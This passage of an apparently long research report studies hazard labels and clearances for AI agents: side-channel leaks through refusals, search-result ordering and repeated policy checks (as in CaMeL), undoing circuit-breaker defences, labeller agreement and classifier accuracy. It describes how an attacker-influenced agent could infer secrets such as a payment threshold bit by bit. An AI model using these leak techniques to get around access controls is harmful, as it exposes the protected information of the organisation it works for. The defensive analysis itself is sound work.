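Hiding the text lets the system complete the most tasks, but whatever the answers contain still enters the main model's context. The variable's name does too, and in FIDES that name includes the tool and field the text came from.

Another problem with using a quarantined model for this purpose is that the model itself reads the text. This matters little against prompt injection, because the model can't act on the malicious text. But if the aim is to keep models from learning how to attack a water plant, a second model has now learned it. A strict reading of the rule would require the quarantined model to have its own clearance for the text. One could argue for clearance because the model has no tools, but that only limits what the model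 might do and doesn't protect against a user who wants the answer.

Costa and colleagues' experiments also give little direct evidence about this use. FIDES can hide text in a variable if the text is less trusted or more confidential than the context, but in their tests it did this only with less trusted text.

### What a refusal can reveal

An explicit flow copies information from one place to another, as when a model quotes a file in an email. An implicit flow reveals information through what a program does or fails to do, such as which tools an agent calls. Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee, explicit secrecy, that covers only explicit flows. It requires that, for any fixed series of steps the agent could follow, changing the secrets does not change what those steps write to public places. It also does not cover timing.

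A refused read can still produce an implicit flow. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, considers an agent that asks for a protected record. The framework refuses, so no protected data enters the context. But the refusal can reveal that the record exists, and the stated reason may reveal what kind of record it is. An agent under an attacker's influence can then pass this information on, and ordinary label tracking won't detect the leak because there was no data to label.

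Chinaei's defence logs the refusal and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. It stopped the attack in all three scenarios he tested, but this demonstrates the idea more than it measures how well it works. The defence also acts too late to limit what the model knows, because it controls what the agent does after the refusal, and the model has already learned about the record by then.

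Copilot showed this behaviour in a test described in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The tester asked about Project Bunny, an invented project mentioned in a labelled email. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents because of the label. This is harmless for many secrets, but sometimes a document's existence is the sensitive part. A file name or title can reveal even more. If the approvals page is titled "Second signature required above $40,000", hiding the page but showing the title protects very little.

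The order of search results can have the same effect. Suppose the agent searches for a particular payment limit, and the framework ranks all the pages before it removes the restricted ones. If the results start at number two, the model can infer that a restricted page was the best match. It might then find the correct figure by changing the limit in the query and watching for the gap.

Small leaks add up when an agent can repeat its attempts. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes this problem in CaMeL, another defence for agents. CaMeL tracks labels inside a program, but a loop outside the tracked part runs the program again after a failure. Each run reveals whether the policy blocked it, and whether it was blocked can depend on one bit of a secret. By repeating the run with small changes, an attacker can extract the whole secret one bit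 at a time.

An agent that can ask whether a given amount needs a second signature could quickly find the payment threshold. If the threshold is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100,000, the agent can halve the remaining range with each answer. Seventeen answers are always enough, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072, which is more than 100,000.

A stronger requirement would cover these cases. Imagine two copies of the company's documents, d and d′, that are the same except for texts above the model's clearance. The model's context should be the same whichever copy the agent is using:

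if d and d′ agree on every x with hazard(x) ⊑ clearance(model), then context(d) = context(d′).

This is a version of noninterference, the standard guarantee that hidden inputs don't affect visible results. To meet it, a framework would have to return the same message for a forbidden file as for a missing one, remove restricted pages before ranking the rest, and label titles as well as contents. It would also have to hide the hazard labels from the model, because a list of restricted files shows where to look. People can still get an explanation from a log, as they do in Agentic Workflows. But the model will sometimes tell a user that a page doesn't exist when it does.

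Existing guarantees fall somewhat short of this. Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for every agent written in their small programming language, but their theorem allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes. GitHub's threat model for Agentic Workflows excludes side channels and covert channels, which carry information by unintended routes such as timing.

Even a framework that met the requirement for documents couldn't meet it for the whole company. The payment system has to request a second signature when one is due, and an agent that submits payments will see those requests. The agent could learn the threshold from them without opening the handbook.

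### What models know without the text

A developer could instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests how far this helps when such text later appears in the context. The researchers filtered out documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained several language models from scratch. The models were fairly small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Without such text in the context, the filtered models did no better than chance on a test where they had to judge each possible answer separately.

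O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models an open-book test. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. An expert was supposed to know each answer without the abstract, while a non-expert was supposed to find the question hard without it and trivial with it. When the abstract was in the context, the filtered models performed well, as did the model trained on unfiltered data.

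This is direct evidence that a model can use a dangerous text in its context even if nobody taught it the subject. But the experiment only tested reading, since the questions were designed to be easy for anyone with the abstract. Combining several documents into a working plan is much harder, and the experiment doesn't show that the filtered models could do that. It also didn't test knowledge of institutions, although there is little reason to think a handbook is harder to read than a biology abstract.

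O'Brien and colleagues found one defence that worked on the open-book test: circuit breaking, which is extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Filtered models with this training were less likely to answer correctly even when the answer was in the text they were given. But when the researchers trained the models further on biology texts and then supplied the abstracts, every defence failed. That attack requires access to the model's parameters, which an ordinary user of a company's agent wouldn't have. Circuit breaking is still a poor substitute for a label, because it applies to a whole subject and can't distinguish between two readers of the same page.

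O'Brien and colleagues suggest an arrangement very close to a clearance. A company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and let the model consult the database only when working for a trusted user. They also note that a search tool may give a malicious user little extra help if the user could run the same search without the model.

Conversely, a context label can't remove what a model learned in training. The model trained on unfiltered data did better than those trained on filtered data on closed-book questions about the same dangerous subjects, and in those tests the context contained no document for a framework to block.

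That knowledge is easily restored if it is only suppressed after training. Models that relied on circuit breaking alone quickly recovered it after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which suggests they had never lost it. The filtered models did not recover it from that text, and they also resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training on the biology itself.

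## What makes institutional or operational knowledge hazardous, and do experts agree?

Somebody has to read a text, such as a handbook page on payment approvals, and choose its hazard label before a framework can compare that label with a model's clearance. The label is unreliable if a second reader would have chosen a different one.

### Kinds of information hazard

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes.

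A data hazard comes from specific facts, such as a blueprint for a weapon. On the approvals page, those facts are the payment limit, the signers' names and the holiday arrangements. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such details. An example is splitting a payment to stay below a limit, though language models presumably know this already. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already known. A list of the company's weakest payment controls would save a thief a long search, even if the handbook describes each of them somewhere.

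Bostrom's term "enemy hazard", meaning information that makes an opponent stronger, fits a thief who exploits a firm's processes better than his term "template hazard" does. One of his examples of an enemy hazard is a burglar who knows where people keep their money and when they will be home. The approvals page is fairly close to that, since it shows who controls the money and who is away. Bostrom does mention a firm's processes and organisational structure under template hazards, but there he has in mind a competitor who copies a good process.

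People can use the typology to notice hazards they might otherwise miss, but not to assign labels. Almost any fact about a company, including its opening hours, is an enemy hazard to some degree, and Bostrom deliberately left aside how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the information's benefits.

### What a labelling rule has to specify

A labelling rule needs a narrowly defined subject. A rule about "finance" would cover the lunch allowance. Limiting it to "controls that stop one person from moving money alone" would still cover the approvals page but leave out the page on parking.

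The hazard also depends on the level of detail. A thief learns almost nothing from reading that a company requires two signatures for large payments, because many companies do. The exact limit and the names of the people who stand in for the signers during holidays are much more useful to the thief.

The rule should also name the actions that the text would make easier, such as avoiding a required second signature, so that a reviewer can check a page for them. A criterion like "could help a criminal" is too broad because it applies even to a street map.

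The model's tools determine which of those actions it can take. An agent that can only search the handbook could explain to a user how to split a payment, while an agent with a payment tool can split it directly. An agent with email can also write to a stand-in while the usual signer is away.

Finally, a text adds little if the reader already knows its contents. An agent that has learned the limit from months of submitting payments would learn mainly the names from the page.

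| The agent's task | What the page adds | What the agent could do with it | Reasonable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer employees' questions, with no other tools | The limit and the names | Tell an employee, who could open the page anyway | Ordinary |
| Submit payments, with no experience of the company | The limit and the names | Split a payment to avoid the second signature | Restricted |
| Submit payments, after months of doing so | Mainly the names | Split a payment, which it could do without the page | Restricted only because of the names, if at all |
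| Search old records for split payments | The limit, which it needs for the task | Very little, because it can only read records | Ordinary |

The page is the same in all four rows, so a single label can't be right for every agent. A framework could partly handle this by basing the label on the subject, the detail and the actions, and basing the clearance on the agent's task and tools. Novelty is harder to include because it changes while the agent works.

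In principle, one can measure what a text adds by giving a model the same harmful task with and without it:

gain(x) = P(success with x) − P(success without x).

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, made this comparison for attacks on software. Their benchmark contains 430 tasks, each built on a security flaw. Experts considered a proof of concept for each flaw, which is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, and scored how close it would bring someone to an actual attack:

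- 1 if an attack would still need major new research;
- 2 if the demonstration gives an attacker a limited foothold;
- 3 if it gives a dangerous capability that still needs some engineering;
- 4 if it already does harm, or would after a trivial change.

Two language models then tried to turn some of the flaws into working attacks, once with a proof of concept and once without.

| Model | Score | Attacks built without the proof of concept | Attacks built with it | Gain |
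|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 13 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 | 41 points |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 3 | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 29 points |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 4 | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 | 19 points |

DeepSeek gained most from the demonstrations that scored 4. MiMo gained more from those that scored 3, apparently because it could already build most of the other attacks unaided. With so few tasks, some of this difference may be luck, but it is consistent with the idea that a text's hazard depends on what its reader can already do. Success rates don't capture the full benefit, since both models also used far fewer tokens when they had a proof of concept that scored 3 or 4.

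A company could test its own pages in the same way, by giving an agent a simulated payment system and asking it to bypass the controls. Testing every page with every agent would be impractical, so most labels would still depend on somebody's judgement.

### How classification guides turn harm into lists

The US military's secrecy levels have the same problem. Information is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret depending on whether its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage. The U.S. Army's *Standardized Methodology for Making Classification Decisions*, a memorandum to its security staff, describes these definitions as subjective and recommends a standard method for making "an objective decision about a subjective issue".

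Most people who mark documents look up the contents in a classification guide and never have to interpret "serious damage" themselves. According to the Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), a senior official with written authority decides which specific items of information in a programme need protection, and must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The official lists each item in the guide with a classification level, a reason and an end date or event.

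The official finds the items by working through a long series of questions, such as how knowledge of a weak point would help someone plan countermeasures, whether other countries already know about it, and whether secrecy can protect it or the system itself makes it obvious. The Department of Defense also supplies lists of candidates. Some concern weapons, such as their range and rate of fire, but others are operational knowledge in the ordinary sense, including stockpiles, supply plans and repair cycles.

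Entries in a classification guide must be exact. An official may not write a range such as "Unclassified to Secret", because people would interpret it for themselves and mark too much or too little. If there is significant doubt about whether information needs classification, it stays unclassified. Officials must also find out what others have already published, and review each guide at least every five years.

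A company could write an entry like this for its agents:

- **Item:** the amount above which a payment needs a second signature.
- **Label:** restricted for agents that can submit payments.
- **Reason:** an agent could split a payment to avoid the signature.
- **Ends:** when the payment system detects split payments by itself.

Someone still has to decide whether the limit belongs on the list, and that decision is as subjective as before. But they make it once, and then a clerk or a program only has to check whether a page contains the limit.

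### Agreement among people

Saebo and colleagues recruited three security experts, with more than five years of practical experience on average, to score the proofs of concept in their benchmark. Each expert scored all 430 from 1 to 4 or answered "uncertain", which happened 24 times. Experts had to assume the least dangerous demonstration that would still prove the flaw, and to ignore claims that a request was for research or authorised testing. If they couldn't decide, they were to consider how skilled a person would have to be to finish the attack. They also had worked examples.

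Even so, two experts gave the same score in only 52.5% of 1,242 comparisons. They were within one band of each other in 86.8%.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Nearly 45% of the final scores were 4s, so two people who picked scores at random in the same proportions would match about 31% of the time. Krippendorff's α corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

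The α statistic is 1 if the raters always agree and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. For ordered scores, a disagreement of three bands counts more than a disagreement of one. The experts' α was 0.615, so their disagreement was a little under 40% of what chance would produce.

A framework that either admits or blocks a text needs only one cut-off. Saebo and colleagues put theirs between 2 and 3, and two experts' ratings fell on the same side of it in 82.4% of comparisons. In the other 17.6%, one expert would have admitted the text and the other would have blocked it. Agreement might have been lower if the experts had not been able to ask for a language model's opinion before answering.

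Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, obtained higher agreement when they divided harm into parts. They gave 173 answers from language models to doctoral researchers, with three specialists in the relevant field for each answer. The questions were dangerous ones about science. The researchers checked the facts, wrote out the plan that the answer would support and looked for missing steps, which took about an hour and a half per answer. They then gave each answer three scores:

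- executability, or how complete and workable the plan is, from 1 to 4;
- net-new risk, or how hard it would be to find the same information elsewhere, from 1 to 4;
- overall harm, from 1 to 5.

Experts agreed more on executability (Krippendorff's α = 0.811) and net-new risk (0.768) than on overall harm (0.568). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how people weigh executability and risk when judging overall harm. For example, experts may disagree about whether a complete plan for something minor is more worrying than a vague plan for something terrible.

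That is plausible, but the definitions may explain much of the difference in agreement. The levels of executability had descriptions, such as a plan with critical gaps or one with only minor gaps. The levels of overall harm were little more than "minor", "moderate" and "high". Experts might have agreed on overall harm too if the researchers had described its levels as concretely.

Li and colleagues also combined the scores into a single measure, with an even higher α of 0.832. Its formula is

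S = H · R · (E + N) / 8,

where H is the severity of the question from 1 to 5, R is 0 if the model refused and 1 otherwise, E is executability and N is net-new risk. The experts judged only E and N in this formula. If all three experts' scores were multiplied by the same H, as seems likely, their results would move together from question to question even where they disagreed about the answer. So 0.832 probably overstates how far they agreed.

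Both parts would be useful for a handbook page, but net-new risk needs a different baseline. Li and colleagues define that risk relative to what an attacker could find in public. The approvals page isn't public, so it would score high on novelty even for an employee who already has access to it.

### Agreement among models

Li and colleagues' highest agreement figure comes from a different exercise, which rated the severity of questions instead of judging answers. Three language models each rated a question, and the majority rating was used. On a sample of 360 questions, that rating matched the human experts' rating in 91.38% of cases and was never more than one level away.

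Assigning these levels takes little judgement, because a fixed table determines each one from the substance's regulatory tier and the intent of the question. A substance on the strictest schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention goes into the highest tier, and an unregulated substance goes into the lowest. Intent ranges from purely defensive to openly malicious. Li and colleagues call this rule application and contrast it with subjective judgement.

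Neither half works well for the approvals page. No treaty lists payment limits, so the page would presumably go into the lowest tier. The levels depend on the intent behind a request, so a question about how approvals work would get level 1 and a request for a way to steal money would get level 3. But whoever labels a handbook page has to do so before knowing what anyone will ask.

In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) measured how far models agree with each other. Five models from five companies sorted 3,133 prompts into requests for runnable code, such as "write a program that records keystrokes", and requests for knowledge, such as "explain how such programs work".

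The statistic here is Fleiss' κ, which also corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement among the five models was 0.876 for the prompts on which all five gave a valid answer. It fell to 0.775 on a collection with many prompts near the boundary between code and knowledge. In a pilot with four categories instead of two, the models agreed less, mostly because they disagreed about which prompts were mixed. Individual models also differed considerably in how many prompts they classified as code. GLM-5 counted 1,467 and Qwen3-Coder-Next counted 1,853, although both answered almost every time.

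Young and Moody had no human labels for comparison, so the models may have made some of the same mistakes. Young and Moody's categories also describe the form of a request, not its danger. All five models could correctly label a question about a company's payment controls "knowledge" and still differ on whether to answer it.

The same experiment shows how much κ depends on the choice of items. In two of the collections, the models labelled nearly everything as code, yet κ was 1.000 in one and −0.001 in the other. When nearly all items have the same label, chance agreement is close to 100%, and a few votes for another label are enough to bring κ down to zero.

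Hazard labels are likely to show high percent agreement but a low κ, because most office documents are harmless. Suppose two people label 1,000 pages and each marks ten as hazardous, with no overlap. They agree on 98% of the pages, but κ is about −0.01. Here κ is the better measure of their agreement, because they never agreed on a hazardous page.

### Why the figures differ

Most of these results are also available as quadratic-weighted κ, a version of κ for two raters that counts a two-level disagreement four times as much as a one-level disagreement.

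| Source | Raters | What they judged | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Pairs of experts | Overall harm of an answer | 0.571 |
| Saebo and colleagues | Pairs of experts | How close a demonstration is to an attack | 0.651 |
| Li and colleagues | Pairs of experts | Net-new risk of an answer | 0.775 |
| Li and colleagues | Pairs of experts | Executability of an answer | 0.820 |
| Young and Moody | Five models | Code or knowledge | 0.876 (Fleiss' κ) |
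| Li and colleagues | A committee of models and human experts | Severity of a question, under a fixed rule | 0.96 |

These results don't show that models label hazards more consistently than people do. The models had easier tasks, and a committee's majority vote hides disagreements among its members. The 0.96 also compares the committee with the experts, so it doesn't measure how often two experts would have chosen the same level.

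The rubric probably explains much of the gap. In Li and colleagues' study, the same people read the same answers, and their agreement rose from 0.571 to about 0.8 when they had narrower questions with better definitions. But the security experts reached only 0.651 even with a long rubric, so length isn't enough. They had to predict what somebody could do next, whereas the committee had to recognise a regulated substance and a stated purpose.

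The choice of items must also have affected how much the experts agreed. Li and colleagues generated their questions from lists of regulated substances and harmful scenarios, so the wording usually shows the features that determine the level. The security experts scored descriptions of real security flaws, which were not written with a scoring rule in mind. A handbook is more like those descriptions than like the generated questions. To separate the effect of the items from the effect of the rule, the same experts would have to label the same items under both kinds of rule, and none of these studies did that.

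### The missing study of institutional documents

No published study appears to have asked people to label institutional, economic or infrastructure documents by the harm they would enable and then measured whether the labelers agreed. The evidence comes from biology, chemistry and computer security, and from state records such as the diplomatic cables that researchers have used to test classifiers.

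Li and colleagues come closest. Their 12 disciplines include economics, law and sociology, and they drew scenarios from financial crises and legal loopholes. But they labelled questions rather than documents, and they report only one agreement figure for all disciplines combined.

Agreement could be lower than that figure in the fields that matter here, the five disciplines without physical substances. The committee and the experts disagreed on about 31 of the 360 questions. If the sample was spread evenly across disciplines, 150 of the questions came from those five. If all the disagreements were among those 150 questions, agreement in the five disciplines was only about 79%.

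Without a guide, agreement on pages like the approvals page would probably be near the bottom of the table, because no outside authority has listed what is dangerous. A short list of items might raise it considerably. A company could test this by having three of its financial controllers label the same 200 pages before and after receiving the list.

### The danger of overreach

Knowledge of how an institution works is useful to thieves, but also to auditors, journalists and employees with a complaint. Whoever controls the labels could use them to hide embarrassing facts. If management labelled the record of late payments as hazardous, an employee who asked why a supplier hadn't been paid would get no answer.

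Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, make a broader argument of this kind about the methods developers use to make models safe. They warn that a government could stretch "harmful content" to cover whatever it dislikes, perhaps in the name of national security. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, and about half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Hazard labels on incoming text are applied while a model is running, and Ball and Hackemann say such controls are the easiest to misuse because they need little expertise or computing power and leave no trace in the model itself.

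Defenders of labels can reply that people can audit a narrow written rule. The Department of Defense forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. An official must be able to describe the damage, so a reviewer has something to check. Ball and Hackemann, who don't want to stop safety research, recommend that developers disclose their policies, at least to independent auditors, and that researchers build standard tests for suppressed information.

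The strength of this reply depends on the auditor's access and independence. Classification guides are not open to the public even when they are unclassified, because a list of what to protect is useful to an enemy. A company would have the same reason to keep its list private. Ball and Hackemann also point out that state oversight fails when the state misuses the controls.

When honest experts often disagree about a text, an auditor who finds a doubtful label can't easily tell abuse from an ordinary difference of opinion. A list of items helps. If the list contains the payment limit and the names of the stand-ins, an auditor can see that the record of late payments contains neither and ask who labelled it.

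## How reliably do classifiers assign labels that depend on meaning?

A company with 100,000 internal pages can't expect its financial controllers to read and label them all, so it would probably use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to label new texts. Recall is the share of hazardous texts that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hazardous. A classifier can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and published figures are easy to misread.

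### A million diplomatic cables

The closest test on institutional knowledge was published in 2016 and used documents from the 1970s. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues trained classifiers on 981,083 US State Department cables that officials had marked Secret, Confidential, Limited Official Use or Unclassified. The classifiers predicted each cable's mark from its words and from details such as its sender, recipient and subject. Souza and colleagues tried twelve types of classifier and combined the best seven in a weighted vote.

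"Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets" reports finding 90% of the restricted State Department cables (those with any mark except Unclassified) with fewer than 11% false positives. That 11% is the share of flagged cables that were actually unclassified, so it describes precision. The false positive rate in the usual sense, the share of all unclassified cables that were wrongly flagged, was about 19% for the combined classifier. Precision looked good partly because 62% of the sample was restricted, so a program that flagged every cable would have been right 62% of the time.

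The results also depended on which marks the classifier had to find.

| Cables to find | Share of the sample | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All restricted cables | 62% | 90% | 19% | 89% |
| Confidential and Secret | 34% | 78% | 8% | 84% |
| Secret only | 6% | 62% | 1% | 80% |
| Confidential and Secret, with Limited Official Use left out of the sample | 47% | 92% | 6% | 93% |

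Finding Secret cables is the task most like hazard labelling, because few cables were Secret. In that test, the classifier missed 38% of the Secret cables. It labelled 96.6% of all cables correctly, but a program that never labelled anything Secret would have scored about 93.6%.

The label Limited Official Use caused many of the classifier's errors. Unlike Secret and Confidential, it wasn't defined by the damage that disclosure could cause. When Souza and colleagues excluded cables with this label, recall for Secret and Confidential cables rose from 78% to 92%. They doubt that any method could reliably identify Limited Official Use cables. A company can't exclude its own borderline pages, so 78% is the more realistic figure.

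Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes turned out to be human errors. Hundreds of cables were marked Unclassified in the database even though their text showed that they had been confidential. Other cables had arrived as Secret, but officials had forwarded them to another post as Unclassified. One unclassified cable repeated what a confidential informant had told US diplomats about the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son.

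The text of a cable didn't always contain the reason for its mark. One Secret cable only confirms a week's hotel booking in Egypt for two men, and a classifier can't tell from the booking whether the men were on a sensitive mission. A list of who covers for whom in the finance office over the summer would look just as routine, even if it were sensitive.

Souza and colleagues conclude that the consistency of a classifier's labels limits its accuracy. If officials mislabel 5% of documents at random, even a perfect classifier will appear wrong 5% of the time. Expert disagreement has the same effect, since a classifier that agrees with one expert will contradict another. The limit applies mainly to measured accuracy. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, so a classifier may be more consistent than the people who labelled its training data, but showing this requires checking the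 labels again.

The cables also differed from an ordinary office's files because archivists had discarded some of them. The largest discarded groups concerned visas, personnel and financial management, which are probably the subjects closest to a handbook page on payments. The sample also lacked many sensitive cables. The text was missing for 22% of Secret cables but only 6.5% of those marked Unclassified or Limited Official Use.

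### Officials' advice and opinions

The deliberative process privilege lets US agencies withhold passages in which officials discuss a decision before making it. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021) tested whether classifiers could find such passages in the papers of Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice, two lawyers in the Clinton White House. An expert in freedom of information law labelled about 2,700 paragraphs, and a second expert independently labelled 447 of them.

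Baron and colleagues report F₁, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F₁ = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

F₁ is high only if both precision and recall are high. The table gives the best classifier's score in each test, next to the score for flagging every paragraph.

| Papers in the test | Trained on the same person's papers | Trained on the other person's papers | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan's | 70% | 54% | 49% |
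| Rice's | 71% | 57% | 39% |

The same expert labelled all the paragraphs behind these figures, so the drop came from differences between the papers. Kagan and Rice worked on different subjects, and a classifier trained on one person's papers performed poorly on the other's. A company might see a similar drop if it trained a classifier on its finance handbook and used it on engineering manuals.

Keyword search worked even less well. Before labelling anything, the first expert chose words such as "recommendation", "proposal" and "candid". A search for these words found only 32% of the privileged paragraphs in Kagan's papers.

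A language model can label text without any training examples from the agency, which might avoid the problem of unfamiliar files. Larooij and Graus (*To Redact, or not to Redact?*, 2026) tested two models on 4,502 sentences from the same two collections, 29% of them privileged. One was Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a government's own computers, so unreleased documents can stay in the building. The other was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap commercial model from Google.

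Qwen had its highest recall when it had to reason step by step and its instructions included sentences it had misclassified without help. It then found 80% of the privileged sentences with a precision of 54%, which means it wrongly flagged about 27% of the non-privileged sentences. Gemini did about as well with a one-line question.

Results depended heavily on the method. When Larooij and Graus had Qwen check its own first answer and settle disagreements with a third answer, precision rose to 77% but recall fell to 40%. In the cases they examined where a second reading overturned the first, it removed 611 false flags but also 476 correct ones.

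Privileged sentences may be easier to find than hazardous pages, because opinions have a recognisable form. Among the sentences that every version of the method got right, 85% of the privileged ones contained a first-person word such as "I" or "we", compared with 35% of the rest. A handbook page on payment approvals has no such marks and is probably written in the same style as the page on parking. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than the two that Larooij and Graus tested, and would presumably make fewer mistakes.

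As of 2021, Baron and colleagues knew of no US federal agency that used machine learning to find exempt passages. They wanted classifiers to highlight passages for human reviewers, who would still make the decision. The classifier's task is more demanding in an agent framework that blocks pages automatically.

### Filters for dangerous science

Researchers who remove dangerous science from training data have to classify text on a far larger scale. For the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues sorted more than 400 million documents. Their full filter has two stages:

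1. **A word list.** A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers related to dangerous biology, and a second pass removed the less relevant ones. This left 6,178 terms. A document that contains at least two of them goes to the second stage.
2. **A classifier.** A smaller language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, scores the document. The filter removes it if the score is above a threshold.

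O'Brien and colleagues filtered most of the training data with only the word list, which removed 8.42% of documents. On the data for a shorter final phase, they tried both the word list alone, which removed 9.36% of documents, and the full filter, which removed 4.96%.

The word list had a recall of 98% on two labelled test sets, but its precision was only 58% on one and 44% on the other. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure recall or precision on the training data, where they think false positives were common. Even the full filter removed a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, and a news report about oil prices during the pandemic. If one training document in 1,000 was dangerous, nearly 99% of the documents the word list removed from the main data were harmless.

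Mistakes like these did little harm in training, because there were plenty of other documents to learn from. On four tests of general ability, the model trained on text filtered by the word list alone averaged 55.5%, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. However, an agent that has to explain a late payment may need one particular page.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) classifies much smaller units, judging each token (a word or piece of a word) in context because "virus" can refer to either a disease or a computer program. Rathi and Radford tried to keep medicine out of a model while leaving the rest of biology in, as a harmless stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. The token classifier reached an F₁ of 0.894, and a version that judged whole documents reached 0.941. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the labels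 for tokens and documents came from different methods.

These scores are much better than those for privileged passages, probably because medicine is a familiar subject with its own vocabulary. But Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text about medicine, which is only a proxy for text that makes a model better at medicine. A text's subject would be a worse guide to its hazard in a finance office, where nearly every page is about payments but only a few would help someone steal.

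They also tested how much a classifier can improve on poor labels by training a weak classifier and using its labels to train a stronger one. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when the labels applied to tokens, but consistently did worse when they applied to whole documents. So a company that has a cheap model label its pages, then trains a better classifier on those labels, shouldn't count on the better classifier to correct the mistakes.

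### Low error rates on ordinary traffic

The lowest error rates come from classifiers that protect chatbots. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. Its developers write a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution. Language models generate examples of both, and the classifiers learn from them. In an automated test, the system blocked more than 95% of disguised harmful requests. When Anthropic ran it on real traffic to its Claude chatbot, refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

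*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor did better still, flagging 0.05% of real traffic. The successor checks every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute, and runs a more compute-intensive one only on exchanges the first marks as suspicious.

Most people who use a chatbot never ask about anything close to a chemical weapon, so these figures reveal little about how the system treats people who work near the boundary. The overall rate is an average over all groups of users:

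overall rate = Σ (share of traffic from a group × false positive rate for that group).

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about professional chemistry. A classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of those conversations and nothing else would flag 0.03% of all conversations. That is below the successor's 0.05%, yet chemists would find the chatbot almost unusable for work.

The flag rate on ordinary traffic is also partly a choice. For several earlier versions, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This ensures a low rate on ordinary chat, but the classifier could still flag many of a toxicologist's questions.

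The word list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training data, which came from the web, but about 53% of the harmless texts in a test set made up mostly of biology papers and rewritten versions of them. The second figure is inferred from the precision and recall that O'Brien and colleagues report. A trained classifier should do better than a word list, but it also has to separate harmless papers from dangerous ones that use the same vocabulary.

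A company's agents usually specialise, so they are in the same position as the chemist. A classifier that looks for weaknesses in payment controls might flag very little of the company's intranet but still block much of what the finance agent needs, because that agent reads mostly about payments.

More recent results on harder material fall between these extremes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026), a report from Astroware AI, describes two classifiers that detect harmful prompts. Their training data pairs each kind of harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, so that the classifiers can't rely on alarming words. Across seven public test sets, the smaller classifier wrongly flagged an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger one wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. Astroware attributes most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the test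 sets. That is plausible given the experience with the cables, but the company was judging its own product.

Classifiers for prompts can also use signs of the user's intent, which a document may not contain. The paired examples in *HaloGuard 1.0* keep the topic and change the intent, so the classifier learns to recognise what the user wants. The page on payment approvals doesn't show what its readers will do with it.

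### When hazardous documents are rare

Hazardous pages are probably rare in most offices, which makes precision much worse. Let h be the share of documents that are hazardous, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Then

precision = hr ÷ (hr + (1 − h)f).

Suppose that one document in 1,000 is hazardous, and that a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1.5%. Out of 100,000 documents:

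- 100 are hazardous, and the classifier flags 90 of them;
- 99,900 are harmless, and the classifier flags about 1,499 of them.

Precision is 90 ÷ 1,589, or about 5.7%. Each correct flag comes with nearly 17 wrong ones, and ten hazardous documents still get through.

The same formula shows how some of the earlier classifiers would perform if their recall and false positive rate stayed the same but only one document in 1,000 was a true match.

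| Task | Share of true matches in the test | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted cables | 62% | 90% | 19% | 89% | 0.5% |
| Secret cables | 6% | 62% | 1% | 80% | 6% |
| Privileged sentences, Qwen at its highest recall | 29% | 80% | 27% | 54% | 0.3% |
| Dangerous biology papers, word list | 43% | 98% | 53% | 58% | 0.2% |

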